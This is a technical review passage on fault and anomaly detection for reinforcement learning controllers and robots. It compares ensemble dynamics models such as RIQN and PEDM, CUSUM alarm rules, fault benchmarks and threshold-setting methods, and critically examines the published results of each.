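Computation and memory use grow in proportion to the number of networks, in both training and planning. Total training time may grow more slowly, because some of the work does not depend on the ensemble. In *Is Model Ensemble Necessary?*, 200,000 environment steps on a simulated walker took 29.6 hours with a single deterministic network and 60.0 hours with a seven-member probabilistic ensemble, about twice as long. The single network with a smoothed value function took 45.4 hours. A monitor needs much less computation than a planner, because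 it needs only one prediction from each network per step, while a planner simulates many candidate sequences.

Adding networks improves the estimate of disagreement, with diminishing returns, but can't make up for missing data. If the members' predictions scatter like independent Gaussian samples, the standard error of their variance is $\sqrt{2/4}$, or about 71% of the variance, with five networks and about 47% with ten. Disagreement at a single step is therefore a rough signal, which is one reason to average it over several steps or several components of the observation. Lutter and colleagues saw only marginal gains in reward beyond five networks, and *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports no appreciable improvement beyond ten.

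### Steps, hardware time and danger

Most papers measure experience in environment steps, but a reduction in steps may not reduce the other resources needed to collect it. In a simulator, steps use only computing time, so the 125-fold reduction relative to Proximal Policy Optimization may matter little to someone with a fast simulator. Steps are also an imperfect measure of information. A robot that records 100 steps a second collects 50 samples near one pose in half a second, but these share the same load, temperature and direction of approach, so they reveal much less about the variance than 50 separate visits would.

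Collecting experience on a physical machine mainly takes operating time. Canales and colleagues trained their ensemble directly on an 11.5-ton excavator, without a simulator or demonstrations. After 20 minutes it was about as accurate as earlier learned controllers trained on 100 to 150 minutes of data, and after 40 minutes its average deviation from the planned path was below one centimetre at high speed. Frauenknecht and colleagues describe a small, unstable one-wheeled robot that learned to race with 11 minutes of real interaction and substantially outperformed a conventional predictive controller. They reduced the time needed on the robot by using more computation, with a computing cluster running large numbers of simulated trajectories through the ensemble. Engineers can also replace some of the recordings with simulated data, as in the 2026 case of a robotic crane.

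Covering dangerous states is also risky, because a model can learn how a robot falls only from data on falls. During the first episodes on the excavator, Canales and colleagues limited the valve commands to half their range and raised the limit step by step. A separate rule blocked commands that would have pushed a joint out of its permitted range. *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the ensemble to reduce the risk. The agent collects data only where the model's uncertainty is low enough, and the permitted region grows as the model improves. According to Frauenknecht and colleagues, this method reduced failures by two orders of magnitude compared with methods that only keep the expected number of failures below a set limit, although it gives no strict guarantee.

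Training data for a monitor is often less risky to collect than training data for a controller. Engineers record a policy that already works, so they do not need to explore, and the model has to be accurate only in the states that this policy visits. The data can omit dangerous states, because the monitor should raise an alarm if the robot enters one. Omitting harmless but rare states, such as an unusual starting position or a seldom-used route, causes false alarms. More recordings of normal operation reduce these false alarms. A probabilistic predictor needs enough repeated visits to such states to estimate their noise as well as their average outcome.

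## A recurrent model that predicts a full distribution: RIQN, 2021

A Gaussian predictor describes the possible outcomes with only a mean and a variance, and in the bouncing-ball example its best fit was centred on an outcome that never occurs. Danesh and Fern (2021), in *Out-of-Distribution Dynamics Detection*, built a monitor that assumes no particular shape for the distribution. Their recurrent implicit quantile network (RIQN) uses a memory of earlier observations to predict the quantiles of the next observation's distribution. They also published a benchmark of faults in simulated control tasks, which several later teams adopted.

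### Learning a distribution from its quantiles

The quantile at level $\tau$ is the value that the outcome stays below with probability $\tau$. At $\tau=0.5$ it is the median. A network can learn a quantile from individual outcomes if the loss penalises errors in the two directions differently. For an observed value $y$ and a predicted quantile $q$, the loss is

$$\rho_\tau(y,q)=\begin{cases}\tau\,(y-q) & \text{if } y\ge q\\ (1-\tau)\,(q-y) & \text{if } y<q\end{cases}$$

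With $\tau=0.9$, the loss per unit of error is nine times as large for a prediction that is too low as for one that is too high. The derivative of the expected loss with respect to the prediction $q$ is $F(q)-\tau$, where $F(q)$ is the probability of an outcome below $q$. The expected loss is therefore smallest where $F(q)=\tau$.

For the ball that bounces to $-1$ or $+1$ with equal chance, the expected losses are:

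| Level | Prediction −1 | Prediction 0 | Prediction +1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ = 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| τ = 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.25 |

The best prediction is $-1$ at every quantile level below one half and $+1$ at every level above it. The network therefore learns both real outcomes instead of predicting 0, which never occurs. It can also learn a lopsided distribution, such as that of a robot that usually stops at a wall but sometimes slides along it.

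Danesh and Fern took the network design from *Implicit Quantile Networks for Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, by Dabney, Ostrovski and colleagues, which used it to learn the distribution of an agent's future reward. The network takes the quantile level $\tau$ as an extra input, so one network covers all levels. To draw a sample, the monitor picks a random $\tau$ between 0 and 1 and uses the network's output. The training loss is a variant of the one above, made quadratic for small errors to remove the kink at zero.

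### From samples to an anomaly score

RIQN has a separate network for each component of the observation. Each network has a memory layer of 64 cells and predicts its component from past observations. To predict several steps ahead, the monitor samples the next observation, appends it to the history, and repeats this up to a horizon of $\Delta$ steps. To limit the build-up of errors, Danesh and Fern mixed real observations with the networks' own samples during training.

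The anomaly score at step $t$ is the average distance between the samples and the real observation:

$$A_t=\frac{1}{M e}\sum_{i=1}^{M e}\left\lVert s_t-\hat s_t^{(i)}\right\rVert_1$$

Here $e$ is the number of ensemble members, $M$ is the number of samples from each, and the distance is the sum of the absolute errors over all components. With five members and eight samples each, the monitor compares 40 samples with each observation. Four samples per member gave worse results, while 32 or 128 gave no clear benefit.

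This score discards much of what the networks have learned. After a normal bounce to $+1$, half the samples are at distance 0 and half at distance 2, so the score is 1. If the ball sticks to the post at 0, every sample is at distance 1, so the score is also 1. The average distance is the same in both cases, even though the predicted distribution rules out the stuck ball. The distance to the nearest sample would distinguish them, since it is 0 for the normal bounce and 1 for the stuck ball.

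The average distance also does not adjust for noise. On the gravel path from the earlier example, where the standard deviation is 1.0, even an observation exactly at the mean scores about 0.8. On the smooth floor, the fault that shifts the reading by 0.8 gets about the same score, so a single alarm threshold for both surfaces would miss it, as it did with the raw residual.

The best horizon depends on the fault. A sensor that drifts slowly adds almost no error to a one-step prediction, because the observations the networks predict from have already drifted. Over 20 steps, the drift can become large enough to detect. Danesh and Fern found that longer horizons worked better for sensor drift, while a one-step horizon worked much better for a sensor that suddenly shuts down. Longer horizons also delay the alarm.

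### How CUSUM accumulates small errors

A fault may raise the score only slightly, so that no single step stands out. Danesh and Fern turn scores into alarms with the cumulative sum (CUSUM) method, which the statistician E. S. Page published in 1954. A common form of it is

$$G_t=\max\left(0,\;G_{t-1}+A_t-\bar A-k\right)$$

where $\bar A$ is the average score in normal operation and $k$ is a small allowance. The monitor raises an alarm when $G_t$ exceeds a threshold $h$. In normal operation the allowance keeps pulling the sum back to zero.

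Suppose $\bar A=0.10$, $k=0.02$ and $h=0.10$. Normal scores of 0.10, 0.14, 0.07 and 0.09 produce sums of 0, 0.02, 0 and 0. A fault then raises the scores to 0.14, 0.16, 0.15 and 0.15, which produce sums of 0.02, 0.06, 0.09 and 0.12. The fourth sum exceeds $h$ and triggers the alarm. The first faulty score, 0.14, also appeared among the normal scores, so it could not have revealed the fault by itself. If a fault raises the average score by $\delta$, the delay is roughly $h/(\delta-k)$ steps. A fault with $\delta$ below $k$ may never trigger an alarm.

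Aljaafari, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *DEEDEE*, describe CUSUM as an application of Abraham Wald's sequential test, which adds up evidence for one hypothesis against another until it crosses a limit. If the scores are Gaussian with variance $\sigma^2$, the evidence from one score is the logarithm of its likelihood ratio:

$$\frac{\delta}{\sigma^2}\left(A_t-\bar A-\frac{\delta}{2}\right)$$

This is the CUSUM increment with $k=\delta/2$, multiplied by a constant, so the best allowance is half the shift that the engineers want to detect. They seldom know the size of that shift in advance.

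Danesh and Fern used a threshold of 0.01 and an allowance of 0.0018. In *Novelty Detection in Reinforcement Learning with World Models*, Zollicoffer, Eaton and colleagues (2023) ran RIQN on games and simulated robots and tuned both values for each environment. Their thresholds ranged from 0.0000001 to 0.1. The code Danesh and Fern (2021) released as *recurrent implicit quantile networks* has an option to derive a threshold from a false-alarm rate the user accepts.

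Nasvytis and colleagues criticise earlier detectors, including RIQN, for judging each step by itself. This criticism applies to RIQN's AUROC, which Danesh and Fern computed from the scores of individual steps, but not to its alarms.

### The benchmark

The first version of the benchmark has ten settings: three classic control tasks, such as balancing a pole on a cart, four simulated walking or running robots, and three autopilots in a simulator of the F-16 fighter jet. In each test run, the system works normally until a random moment, when one of four sensor faults begins. The faults are random noise, a reading that drops to zero, a reading multiplied by a constant, and a drift that grows over time. Danesh and Fern corrupted at most 20% of the observation's components and chose fault strengths that did not make the controller fail immediately, because a crash is easy to detect but detecting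 it then is too late to be useful. The table gives the fault strengths for four of the tasks, with the average reward before and after the faults.

| Task | Noise (mean, standard deviation) | Calibration factor | Drift rate | Normal reward | Reward with faults |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot | 2, 2 | 10 | 1/200 | −79 | −96 |
| CartPole | 1, 2 | 3 | 1/5,000 | 500 | 431 |
| Ant | 0, 1 | 2 | 1/10,000 | 3,297 | 2,164 |
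| HalfCheetah | 0, 0.12 | 1.25 | 1/50,000 | 2,821 | 2,062 |

An expanded 2022 version of the benchmark covers the seven control and robot tasks and adds four faults in the dynamics, which Aljaafari and colleagues list as wind from the left, wind from the right, altered gravity and changes to the agent's body. Haider and colleagues describe the benchmark as consisting only of observation noise, which fits only the first version.

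Danesh and Fern generated 10,000 nominal trajectories with trained controllers. A full CartPole episode has 500 steps, so 10,000 full episodes would contain about 5 million transitions. Zollicoffer and colleagues trained their copy of RIQN on one million transitions, which they understood to be the recommended amount. Both figures are at least ten times the number of transitions PETS needed to learn a whole task. Danesh and Fern did not test how much data RIQN needs.

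### RIQN against deterministic predictors

In the first version, with a one-step horizon and only sensor faults, RIQN's AUROC was between 0.91 and 0.95 in all ten settings. Alarms came after 2 to 4.5 steps on average, and 2.4% to 7% of normal steps set off false alarms. With a ten-step horizon, the AUROC was similar, but the delay rose to between 11 and 15 steps.

The expanded version compares RIQN with two deterministic predictors. One is a recurrent network that outputs a single value. The other is a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees. The forest has no memory, so it receives a fixed window of past observations. The comparison also includes a variant of RIQN that averages its samples at each step. The table averages the published one-step results over the seven environments.

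| Model | AUROC, sensor faults | AUROC, changed dynamics | Delay, changed dynamics | False alarms, changed dynamics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RIQN | 0.96 | 0.83 | 4.2 steps | 10% |
| RIQN with averaged samples | 0.97 | 0.82 | 6.2 steps | 12% |
| Deterministic recurrent network | 0.97 | 0.78 | 7.2 steps | 14% |
| Random forest | 0.84 | 0.77 | 8.1 steps | 16% |

Predicting a full distribution helped little with detecting sensor faults. RIQN's average is pulled down by one environment, the two-legged Walker2D, where its AUROC is 0.74. The models rank in almost the reverse of their usual order there, so the published table may contain an error. Without Walker2D, RIQN averages 0.99 and the deterministic network 0.97. RIQN's lead is larger on changed dynamics, where it also raised alarms three steps earlier and gave fewer false alarms.

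Danesh and Fern attribute this lead to RIQN's ability to model aleatoric uncertainty. That explanation is incomplete, because these simulators contain little randomness. Much of the apparent noise probably comes from information missing from the observations and from the limits of the networks. RIQN's memory also helped it detect anomalies. When Danesh and Fern replaced the memory with a fixed window of past observations, AUROC fell from 0.89 to 0.78 on Acrobot and from 0.87 to 0.80 on Ant.

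No model came close to a usable false-alarm rate, and Danesh and Fern call for improvement by orders of magnitude. The AUROC figures may also be somewhat too high because they do not come from a matched-time comparison.

### Actions and the ensemble

Later papers disagree about what RIQN takes as input. Zollicoffer and colleagues say it takes pairs of states and actions, while Aljaafari and colleagues say it predicts from past observations alone. Danesh and Fern's own description supports the second account, since they write that the original network used state-action pairs and that they changed this. Because RIQN's input doesn't include actions, it learns how the environment and one particular controller behave together. If the controller always chooses the same action in the same situation, the networks can learn its choices implicitly. If engineers retrain the controller, its new behavior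 may look like a fault even when the environment has not changed. When a controller acts partly at random, the variation in its actions widens the predicted distribution and can hide real faults.

RIQN uses an ensemble of five networks because the output of a single quantile network doesn't indicate whether a situation occurred in training. For an unfamiliar situation, the network still outputs a distribution, which may be narrow and wrong. The five networks differ in their starting conditions and training settings. Averaged over the seven environments, the ensemble raised the one-step AUROC from 0.82 for a single network to 0.87. This gain is about as large as RIQN's lead over the deterministic network on changed dynamics, so that lead is evidence for the quantile output only if both models used ensembles of the same size.

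The score does not show how much of the uncertainty is epistemic, meaning due to a lack of knowledge. If two ensemble members predict 0 and 2 and the observation is 1, the score is 1, even though their average prediction is right. A single network that assigns equal probability to 0 and 2 gets the same score. Danesh and Fern did not measure how well their ensemble captures epistemic uncertainty.

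### When the environment itself is random

*Out-of-Distribution Dynamics Detection in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Chobanov, 2023), a master's thesis at the University of Edinburgh, argues that RIQN may be unsuitable where the same action can have several outcomes. Only some of its samples will match the outcome that occurs, and the rest add to the anomaly score even when nothing is wrong. Chobanov did not run RIQN to check this, but his test environment makes it possible to estimate the effect.

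The environment is a 10 by 10 grid in which the agent moves in the chosen direction with probability $1-p$ and in the opposite direction with probability $p$. The fault rotates all movements by 90 degrees. Suppose $p=0.1$, the agent tries to move right, and a perfectly trained RIQN predicts one step ahead. A step to the right scores 0.2, because a tenth of the samples are two squares away. A step to the left is also normal but scores 1.8, and a rotated step scores only slightly more, 2.0. The observations in Chobanov's test are also wrong 10% of the time, which would make the two even harder to tell apart.

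Chobanov's detector instead hides parts of a short recording and reconstructs them from the observations on both sides. Later observations show which way the agent went, so the detector does not have to predict which of several possible outcomes will occur. Detection is delayed, however, because it requires observations from after the event. The detector was trained on 200 episodes and correctly accepted 99% of normal recordings. The table shows its F1 score on faulty recordings, which combines the share of faults found with the share of alarms that were correct.

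| Chance of moving the wrong way | F1 score |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.98 |
| 0.2 | 0.79 |
| 0.3 | 0.90 |
| 0.4 | 0.36 |

Chobanov suspects that a problem with the training or the data caused the dip at 0.2. At 0.4, the agent mostly wanders back and forth around one place before the fault and does much the same after it. Sensor noise also hides faults. In a task where a car must rock its way up a hill, the F1 score was about 0.97 with low or moderate noise but only about 0.4 at the highest noise level when the engine lost most of its force.

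His detector cannot detect a change in the probabilities alone. If the chance of moving the wrong way rises from 0.1 to 0.3, every movement is still one that occurred in training. RIQN with CUSUM might do better, because in the idealised calculation above, its average score would rise from 0.36 to 0.68 and the cumulative sum would grow until it set off an alarm.

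## An ensemble of probabilistic models: PEDM, 2023

RIQN doesn't take actions as input, and its average-distance score penalizes normal outcomes when several are possible. Haider and colleagues changed both in their probabilistic ensemble dynamics model (PEDM). They trained the type of ensemble that PETS uses for planning to predict the next observation from the current observation and the action, and scored each step by the best prediction instead of the average. In 2025, Aljaafari and colleagues still called PEDM the state of the art.

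Haider and colleagues also wanted to catch different faults, namely severe changes in the transition function, such as a heavier body, a weaker motor or an outside force. They regard sensor noise as well understood, because classical methods for noisy signals also work for most agents.

### From recordings to an alarm

PEDM works with any policy. In the experiments, the policy came from TD3, a standard model-free algorithm, and had finished training before the monitor's data collection began. The procedure has five steps:

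1. The policy runs for 50 episodes under normal conditions while the engineers record every transition.
2. Five Gaussian networks, each with its own random starting weights and bootstrap sample, learn from 45 of these episodes by minimising the negative log-likelihood.
3. The other five episodes pass through the trained ensemble, and their anomaly scores determine the alarm threshold.
4. During deployment, each network draws 200 random samples from its Gaussian at every step. This gives 1,000 candidates for the next observation.
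5. Once the real observation arrives, the monitor computes the mean squared error of every candidate and keeps the smallest as the anomaly score.

For an observation with $d$ components, the score is

$$S_t=\min_{b,k}\;\frac{1}{d}\sum_{i=1}^{d}\left(\hat s^{(b,k)}_{t+1,i}-s_{t+1,i}\right)^2$$

where $b$ runs over the five networks and $k$ over the 200 samples from each. PEDM predicts only one step ahead. Learned models are accurate over short horizons and poor over long ones, and a monitor receives a fresh observation at every step anyway.

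The number of transitions depends on the length of an episode, which differs between the four tasks.

| Task | Steps per episode | Components of the observation | Transitions for training | Transitions for the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cartpole | 200 | 5 | 9,000 | 1,000 |
| HalfCheetah | 1,000 | 23 | 45,000 | 5,000 |
| Pusher | 150 | 20 | 6,750 | 750 |
| Reacher | 150 | 17 | 6,750 | 750 |

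These are small amounts. Danesh and Fern generated 10,000 nominal trajectories for RIQN, 200 times as many episodes. The figures exclude the experience used to train the policy, but an engineer who wants to monitor an agent has already collected that.

The 1,000 samples take some computing time. In a later test on six environments, Mittag and colleagues measured 222 microseconds per transition for PEDM and 1.7 microseconds for their own detector. Their detector also separated faults from normal steps significantly better. PEDM's time is still short compared with the 10,000 microseconds between steps for a robot that takes 100 steps a second.

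### Why the smallest error

RIQN's average distance gave the same score to a normal bounce of the ball and a ball stuck to the post, whereas the distance to the nearest sample would distinguish them. PEDM's score uses this smallest distance. Haider and colleagues reason that one correct prediction should be enough to call a step normal.

PEDM would still miss the stuck ball because each of its networks outputs a single Gaussian. The networks' samples would cover the whole range between the two real outcomes, and one sample would fall within a few thousandths of the stuck ball. Taking the minimum handles several outcomes only if the predicted distribution has several peaks or different networks happen to predict different outcomes.

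The minimum is more useful where the noise level varies. In one dimension, the expected distance from an observation $x$ to the nearest of $n$ samples is roughly

$$\frac{1}{2\,n\,p(x)}$$

where $p$ is the predicted density and the samples lie close together around $x$. The distance is small wherever the model considers an outcome plausible. On the gravel path, a reading two standard deviations from the mean is still only about 0.01 from the nearest sample. On the smooth floor, the outermost of 1,000 samples typically lies 0.32 from the mean, so the fault that shifts the reading by 0.8 is almost 0.5 away from every sample. One threshold can catch this fault on both surfaces' combined data, which neither the raw residual nor RIQN's average distance could do.

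This advantage shrinks as the number of components grows, because 1,000 samples cannot cover a 20-dimensional space. Suppose the robot has 20 sensors with independent noise. A normal step on gravel scores about 0.7, since even the closest sample is wrong in most components. A fault that shifts all 20 readings by 0.8 on the smooth floor scores about 0.55, so a threshold high enough to accept normal steps on gravel would miss it. Haider and colleagues used simulators with little noise, so their results do not show how serious this problem would be on a real machine.

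Haider and colleagues point out that with too many samples, the smallest error approaches zero even for anomalies, though they saw no sign of this with 200 per network. For a reading four standard deviations from the mean, the nearest sample is about 0.8 standard deviations away with 1,000 samples and about 0.004 with a million. The same increase shrinks the scores of normal readings by a factor of about a million, because scores are squared distances. A threshold computed with the same number of samples would therefore still work to some extent, but the score would become a noisy estimate of the likelihood, with the weaknesses that likelihoods have in high dimensions.

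Taking the minimum also makes the monitor depend on its most permissive network. If one of the five networks predicts a very wide distribution in an unfamiliar state, its samples may land near almost any outcome and hide a fault that the other four would have detected. Haider and colleagues report that the minimum still beat the maximum, median and mean in every scenario. They plot the comparison for one scenario, a Reacher arm with disturbed actions.

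### Minor and severe disturbances

In their main tests, Haider and colleagues applied one of five disturbances at a time. They multiplied the mass of all body parts, multiplied the action by a constant, added a constant to the action, added random noise to the action, or pushed on one body part with a constant force. Each disturbance began at a random moment and lasted until the end of the episode. Masses and actions changed by 1% in the minor versions and by up to 100% in the severe ones. They chose severe settings that visibly affected the policy without making it fail completely.

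No detector worked well on minor disturbances. PEDM's AUROC was between 0.47 and 0.58, close to chance. These disturbances changed the policy's reward by at most 1%, so Haider and colleagues consider it acceptable to miss them. On severe disturbances, PEDM had the highest AUROC on three tasks and tied for the highest on HalfCheetah.

| Detector, severe disturbances | Cartpole | HalfCheetah | Pusher | Reacher |
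|---|---|---|---|---|
| PEDM | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.90 |
| Nearest neighbours, without actions | 0.49 | 0.92 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| Nearest neighbours, with actions | 0.65 | 0.93 | 0.81 | 0.76 |
| RIQN | 0.55 | 0.67 | 0.42 | 0.46 |
| Recurrent network, with actions | 0.64 | 0.84 | 0.68 | 0.57 |

The nearest-neighbour detector is much simpler than PEDM. It stores the nominal data and measures how far a new step lies from the closest stored ones. The version that includes actions compares whole transitions, so it has the same information as PEDM but no learned dynamics. It matches PEDM on HalfCheetah and comes close on Pusher.

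PEDM has a large lead on Cartpole for two reasons. First, the policy there lost only 2% of its reward under severe disturbances, because it corrected the errors and kept the cart in familiar states. A detector that uses only states therefore has little to detect. Second, PEDM compares each outcome with the action that produced it, so it can still detect that the cart responds wrongly.

The other cause lies in the evaluation. At the start of each episode, the cart briefly moves from its starting position to a stable one. These steps are rare in the data, so density-based detectors give them high scores, often higher than those of steps after a fault. The AUROC compares steps after the fault with steps before it, so the high early scores count as false alarms. On minor disturbances, they pushed the AUROC of several baselines far below chance, to as low as 0.23. A matched-time comparison would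 remove this effect and probably reduce PEDM's lead on Cartpole.

RIQN's low scores also call for some caution, because Haider and colleagues report training all prediction models on the same 45 episodes, a tiny share of the data RIQN's inventors used. RIQN averaged 0.83 on changed dynamics in Danesh and Fern's expanded benchmark.

Nasvytis and colleagues ran PEDM again on Cartpole and Reacher and reported each disturbance separately.

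| Severe disturbance | Cartpole | Reacher |
|---|---|---|
| Action multiplied | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| Noise on the action | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Constant added to the action | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| Body mass multiplied | 0.90 | 0.56 |
| Outside force | 1.00 | 0.98 |

The averages are 0.96 and 0.89, almost the same as in the original paper, which is good evidence that the results are reproducible. But the Reacher average hides the fact that PEDM detected a severe change in the arm's mass barely better than chance, and slightly worse than a minor change, for which the AUROC was 0.64. On minor disturbances in general, a detector that Nasvytis and colleagues built from features of the recent time series did better than PEDM in nine of ten cases.

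### Drift and other slow faults

Haider and colleagues also ran PEDM on the first version of the sensor-fault benchmark by Danesh and Fern. PEDM and RIQN both reach an average AUROC of about 0.92 across the benchmark's seven control and robot tasks. PEDM scores higher than RIQN on three tasks and lower on four.

The comparison is loose because the two monitors have not been tested under identical conditions on this benchmark. The RIQN figures come from the original paper, and Haider and colleagues could not reproduce them, so they do not claim a more precise comparison. The original paper may omit details needed to reproduce the figures, or the figures may be too high.

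PEDM detects some types of fault much better than others. Its average AUROC over the seven tasks is almost 1.00 for random noise and 0.96 for both sensor shutdown and wrong calibration, but only 0.75 for sensor drift. For drift, its AUROC is 0.57 on Cartpole, while detection is perfect on Acrobot, where the published drift rate is 25 times as high. RIQN also detected drift less well with a one-step horizon than with longer ones, and PEDM predicts only one step ahead.

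Haider and colleagues note that drift also harmed the policy least, which makes a missed alarm less harmful. That holds on average, but drift cut the lunar lander's reward by 13%, and PEDM's AUROC there was only 0.74. An operator may also want to know about a drifting sensor before the reward starts to fall.

Nasvytis and colleagues designed a harder test for one-step predictors. Their environments are noisy from the start, and the anomaly changes only how the noise at one step relates to the noise at earlier steps. The size of the noise stays the same, so a single prediction error looks much as it did before the anomaly. PEDM averaged 0.51 when the observation was only this noise, 0.59 when the noise affected the sensors, and 0.57 when it affected the state itself. The exception was the Reacher arm with sensor noise that carries over from each step to the next, where PEDM averaged 0.84.

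### One plot for four types of model

Haider and colleagues tested whether PEDM needs both probabilistic outputs and an ensemble by replacing its model in turn with a single deterministic network, a single probabilistic network and a deterministic ensemble. They conclude that a monitor should account for uncertainty, preferably both aleatoric and epistemic.

The evidence is one plot of detection rate against false-alarm rate, for one disturbance (an outside force) on one task (HalfCheetah). The paper reports no AUROC values for the four curves and no repeat runs with other random seeds. HalfCheetah is also the task on which the nearest-neighbour detector did as well as PEDM without any model of the dynamics, so it is not the best task for testing which model is needed.

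Another weakness of the design is that the models make different numbers of predictions. A deterministic network makes one, a deterministic ensemble makes five and PEDM makes 1,000. When the score is the smallest error, a model with more predictions has more chances to come close to the observation, so part of the difference between the curves may come from the scoring rule. A clearer test would compare the mean prediction of each model, or give every model the same number of predictions by adding random noise of a fixed size to the deterministic ones.

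The recurrent network with actions, a regression model without an ensemble, allows a rough comparison with PEDM across all four tasks. Under severe disturbances, its AUROC was lower than PEDM's by 0.09 on HalfCheetah, 0.17 on Pusher, 0.32 on Cartpole and 0.33 on Reacher. These gaps are large, but the two detectors also differ in architecture and scoring, so the results are stronger evidence for PEDM as a complete method than for its probabilistic output.

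### When all the networks agree on a wrong prediction

Another of the paper's comparisons keeps the trained ensemble and changes only the anomaly score. It covers all four tasks under severe disturbances.

| Score | Cartpole | HalfCheetah | Pusher | Reacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest error among the samples | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.89 |
| Likelihood of the observation | 0.95 | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.87 |
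| Probability of a more extreme observation | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.87 |
| Variance of the samples | 0.49 | 0.70 | 0.74 | 0.48 |

The variance of the samples is by far the weakest score, and on Cartpole and Reacher it is no better than chance. Haider and colleagues conjecture that the networks often make similar, wrong and overconfident predictions on anomalous states, so the variance stays low when it should rise.

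Suppose the five networks have learned that a certain push moves a block by about 1.00, and they predict 0.98, 0.99, 1.00, 1.01 and 1.02. The variance of these predictions is 0.0002. If someone doubles the block's mass and the block moves by only 0.50, the predictions are wrong by about 0.5, but their variance is still 0.0002.

This example differs slightly from the conjecture. The block is in a familiar position, so the data justify the agreement among the ensemble's predictions, and even perfect uncertainty estimates would stay low. The conjecture concerns states that the fault has made unfamiliar, where the predictions should differ but may not. Both mechanisms fit the results. On Cartpole, the policy keeps the system in familiar states, and the variance is of no use for detecting faults. The higher figures on HalfCheetah and Pusher suggest that some faults there did lead to states where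 the predictions spread out. Haider and colleagues did not measure the variance separately for familiar and unfamiliar states, so the results don't show how much each mechanism contributes.

The score in this test is the variance over all 1,000 samples, so it includes the noise that each network predicts as well as the differences between the networks. Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026), in *OOD-RL-Bench*, tested ensemble disagreement alone, using a single trained policy on a simulated lunar lander with nine types of fault. Disagreement had an average matched-time AUROC of 0.720, compared with 0.874 for their version of PEDM. This is clearly better than chance, though several of the faults corrupt the observations and so make the networks' input itself unfamiliar.

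A poor AUROC after a fault means that low variance is no evidence that the machine is still working normally. The variance may still be useful for judging an action that the agent has not yet taken.

### Why likelihoods weaken in high dimensions

The likelihood uses the same prediction and observation as the smallest error, but it did worse on every task. The gap grew with the number of components in the observation, from 0.01 with 5 components to 0.02 with 17, 0.04 with 20 and 0.09 with 23. Four tasks are too few to establish a trend, and they differ in other ways, but Haider and colleagues expected this order.

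Their explanation begins with the geometry of a Gaussian in many dimensions. Divide each component's error by its standard deviation and add up the squares:

$$D^2=\sum_{i=1}^{d}\frac{(s_i-\mu_i)^2}{\sigma_i^2}$$

If the model is exactly right and the components are independent, $D^2$ follows a chi-squared distribution with mean $d$ and standard deviation $\sqrt{2d}$. With 23 components, a typical normal observation has a $D^2$ of about 23. The density at an observation is $e^{-D^2/2}$ times the density at the mean, so it is about 100,000 times lower when $D^2$ is 23. Almost all the probability lies in a shell around the mean, called the typical set, and almost none lies close to the mean.

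The AUROC depends only on the ranking of steps, so low likelihoods for normal steps would not affect it if they were equally low everywhere. But $D^2$ also varies more from step to step when there are more components. A fault that shifts one component by 3 standard deviations adds 9 to $D^2$ on average, which is more than six times the standard deviation of $D^2$ in normal operation with one component, but only 1.3 times with 23. Adding components also makes such a fault harder to detect with the mean squared error, so this cannot be the whole explanation.

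Errors in the predicted standard deviation probably matter more. In a simulator with almost no noise, a network can learn very small standard deviations. Suppose it predicts 0.001 for one component when its actual errors are around 0.01. That component alone adds about 100 to $D^2$ at every normal step and outweighs the other 22. Such a mistake is more likely when there are more components. Haider and colleagues similarly warn that tiny prediction errors can ruin the likelihood. The sampled score does not divide by the standard deviation, so an error of 0.01 adds only 0.0001 to the sum of squares, which the score then averages over all components.

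The third score in the table, the probability of a more extreme observation, also depends on the predicted standard deviation and did no better than the likelihood. This result limits the practical benefit of a probabilistic predictor, since PEDM's best score measures distance in the original units and uses the predicted variance only to spread out the candidates.

### Setting the threshold

AUROC does not depend on a threshold, but a working monitor needs one. Haider and colleagues tried three rules for setting it that require only normal data: the highest score on the five held-out episodes, 1.5 times that score, and the mean score. The table shows the F1 score for each rule, averaged over the severe disturbances.

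| Threshold | Cartpole | HalfCheetah | Pusher | Reacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest held-out score | 0.92 | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.82 |
| 1.5 times the highest | 0.91 | 0.53 | 0.74 | 0.80 |
| Mean held-out score | 0.62 | 0.83 | 0.71 | 0.78 |

About half the steps in the test are anomalous, so a monitor that raised an alarm at every step would have a precision of about 0.5, a detection rate of 1 and an F1 score of about 0.67. The highest-score rule on HalfCheetah and the mean rule on Cartpole do worse than this, although PEDM's AUROC exceeds 0.9 on both tasks.

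On HalfCheetah, the five held-out episodes contain 5,000 steps, compared with 750 to 1,000 on the other tasks. More steps mean more chances for an unusually high normal score, and a single such score permanently raises the threshold. The highest-score rule therefore becomes less sensitive as engineers collect more data. The mean does not have this problem, but a large share of normal steps score above it, so a monitor that used it as the threshold would raise too many false alarms to be usable.

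The highest-score rule still allows false alarms. If a new normal episode resembles the five held-out ones, each of the six is equally likely to contain the highest score, so the new episode has a one in six chance of setting off at least one false alarm. With 50 held-out episodes, the chance would fall to 1 in 51, but the threshold would be higher. Haider and colleagues call their rules only a first step and acknowledge considerable shortcomings, especially when data is scarce.

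Later tests confirm that a detector with a good AUROC may still rarely raise an alarm. On the lunar lander, Mittag and colleagues set PEDM's threshold at the highest score on held-out normal data. PEDM had the best average AUROC of eight detectors but the slowest alarms, with an average delay of 272 steps out of the 334 that remained in the episode. When a fault multiplied the lander's movements, the AUROC was 0.93 and the average delay was 297 steps. Anomalous scores were higher than normal scores from the same time step, but most stayed below the highest normal score.

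Nasvytis and colleagues combined PEDM with a CUSUM rule and chose its threshold so that about 1% of normal episodes would trigger an alarm. On Cartpole, alarms for severe disturbances came within 3 steps on average. On Reacher, the average delay was 53 steps for action noise and between 192 and 201 steps for the other four disturbances. A delay of about 200 steps means there was no alarm. PEDM still had an AUROC of at least 0.95 on three of these four disturbances.

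### Alarms in time to prevent an accident

In *Can you trust your Agent?*, Haider, Roscher and colleagues (2024) tested whether alarms come early enough for someone or something to intervene, using a simulated robot arm that picks up a box and moves it to a target. They trained PEDM, a nearest-neighbour detector and a recurrent network on 100 normal episodes. They then made the box larger or heavier, replaced it with a sphere, placed it near the edge of the table or made it slide. They defined an accident as the object falling to the floor, or onto the table from more than 10 centimetres.

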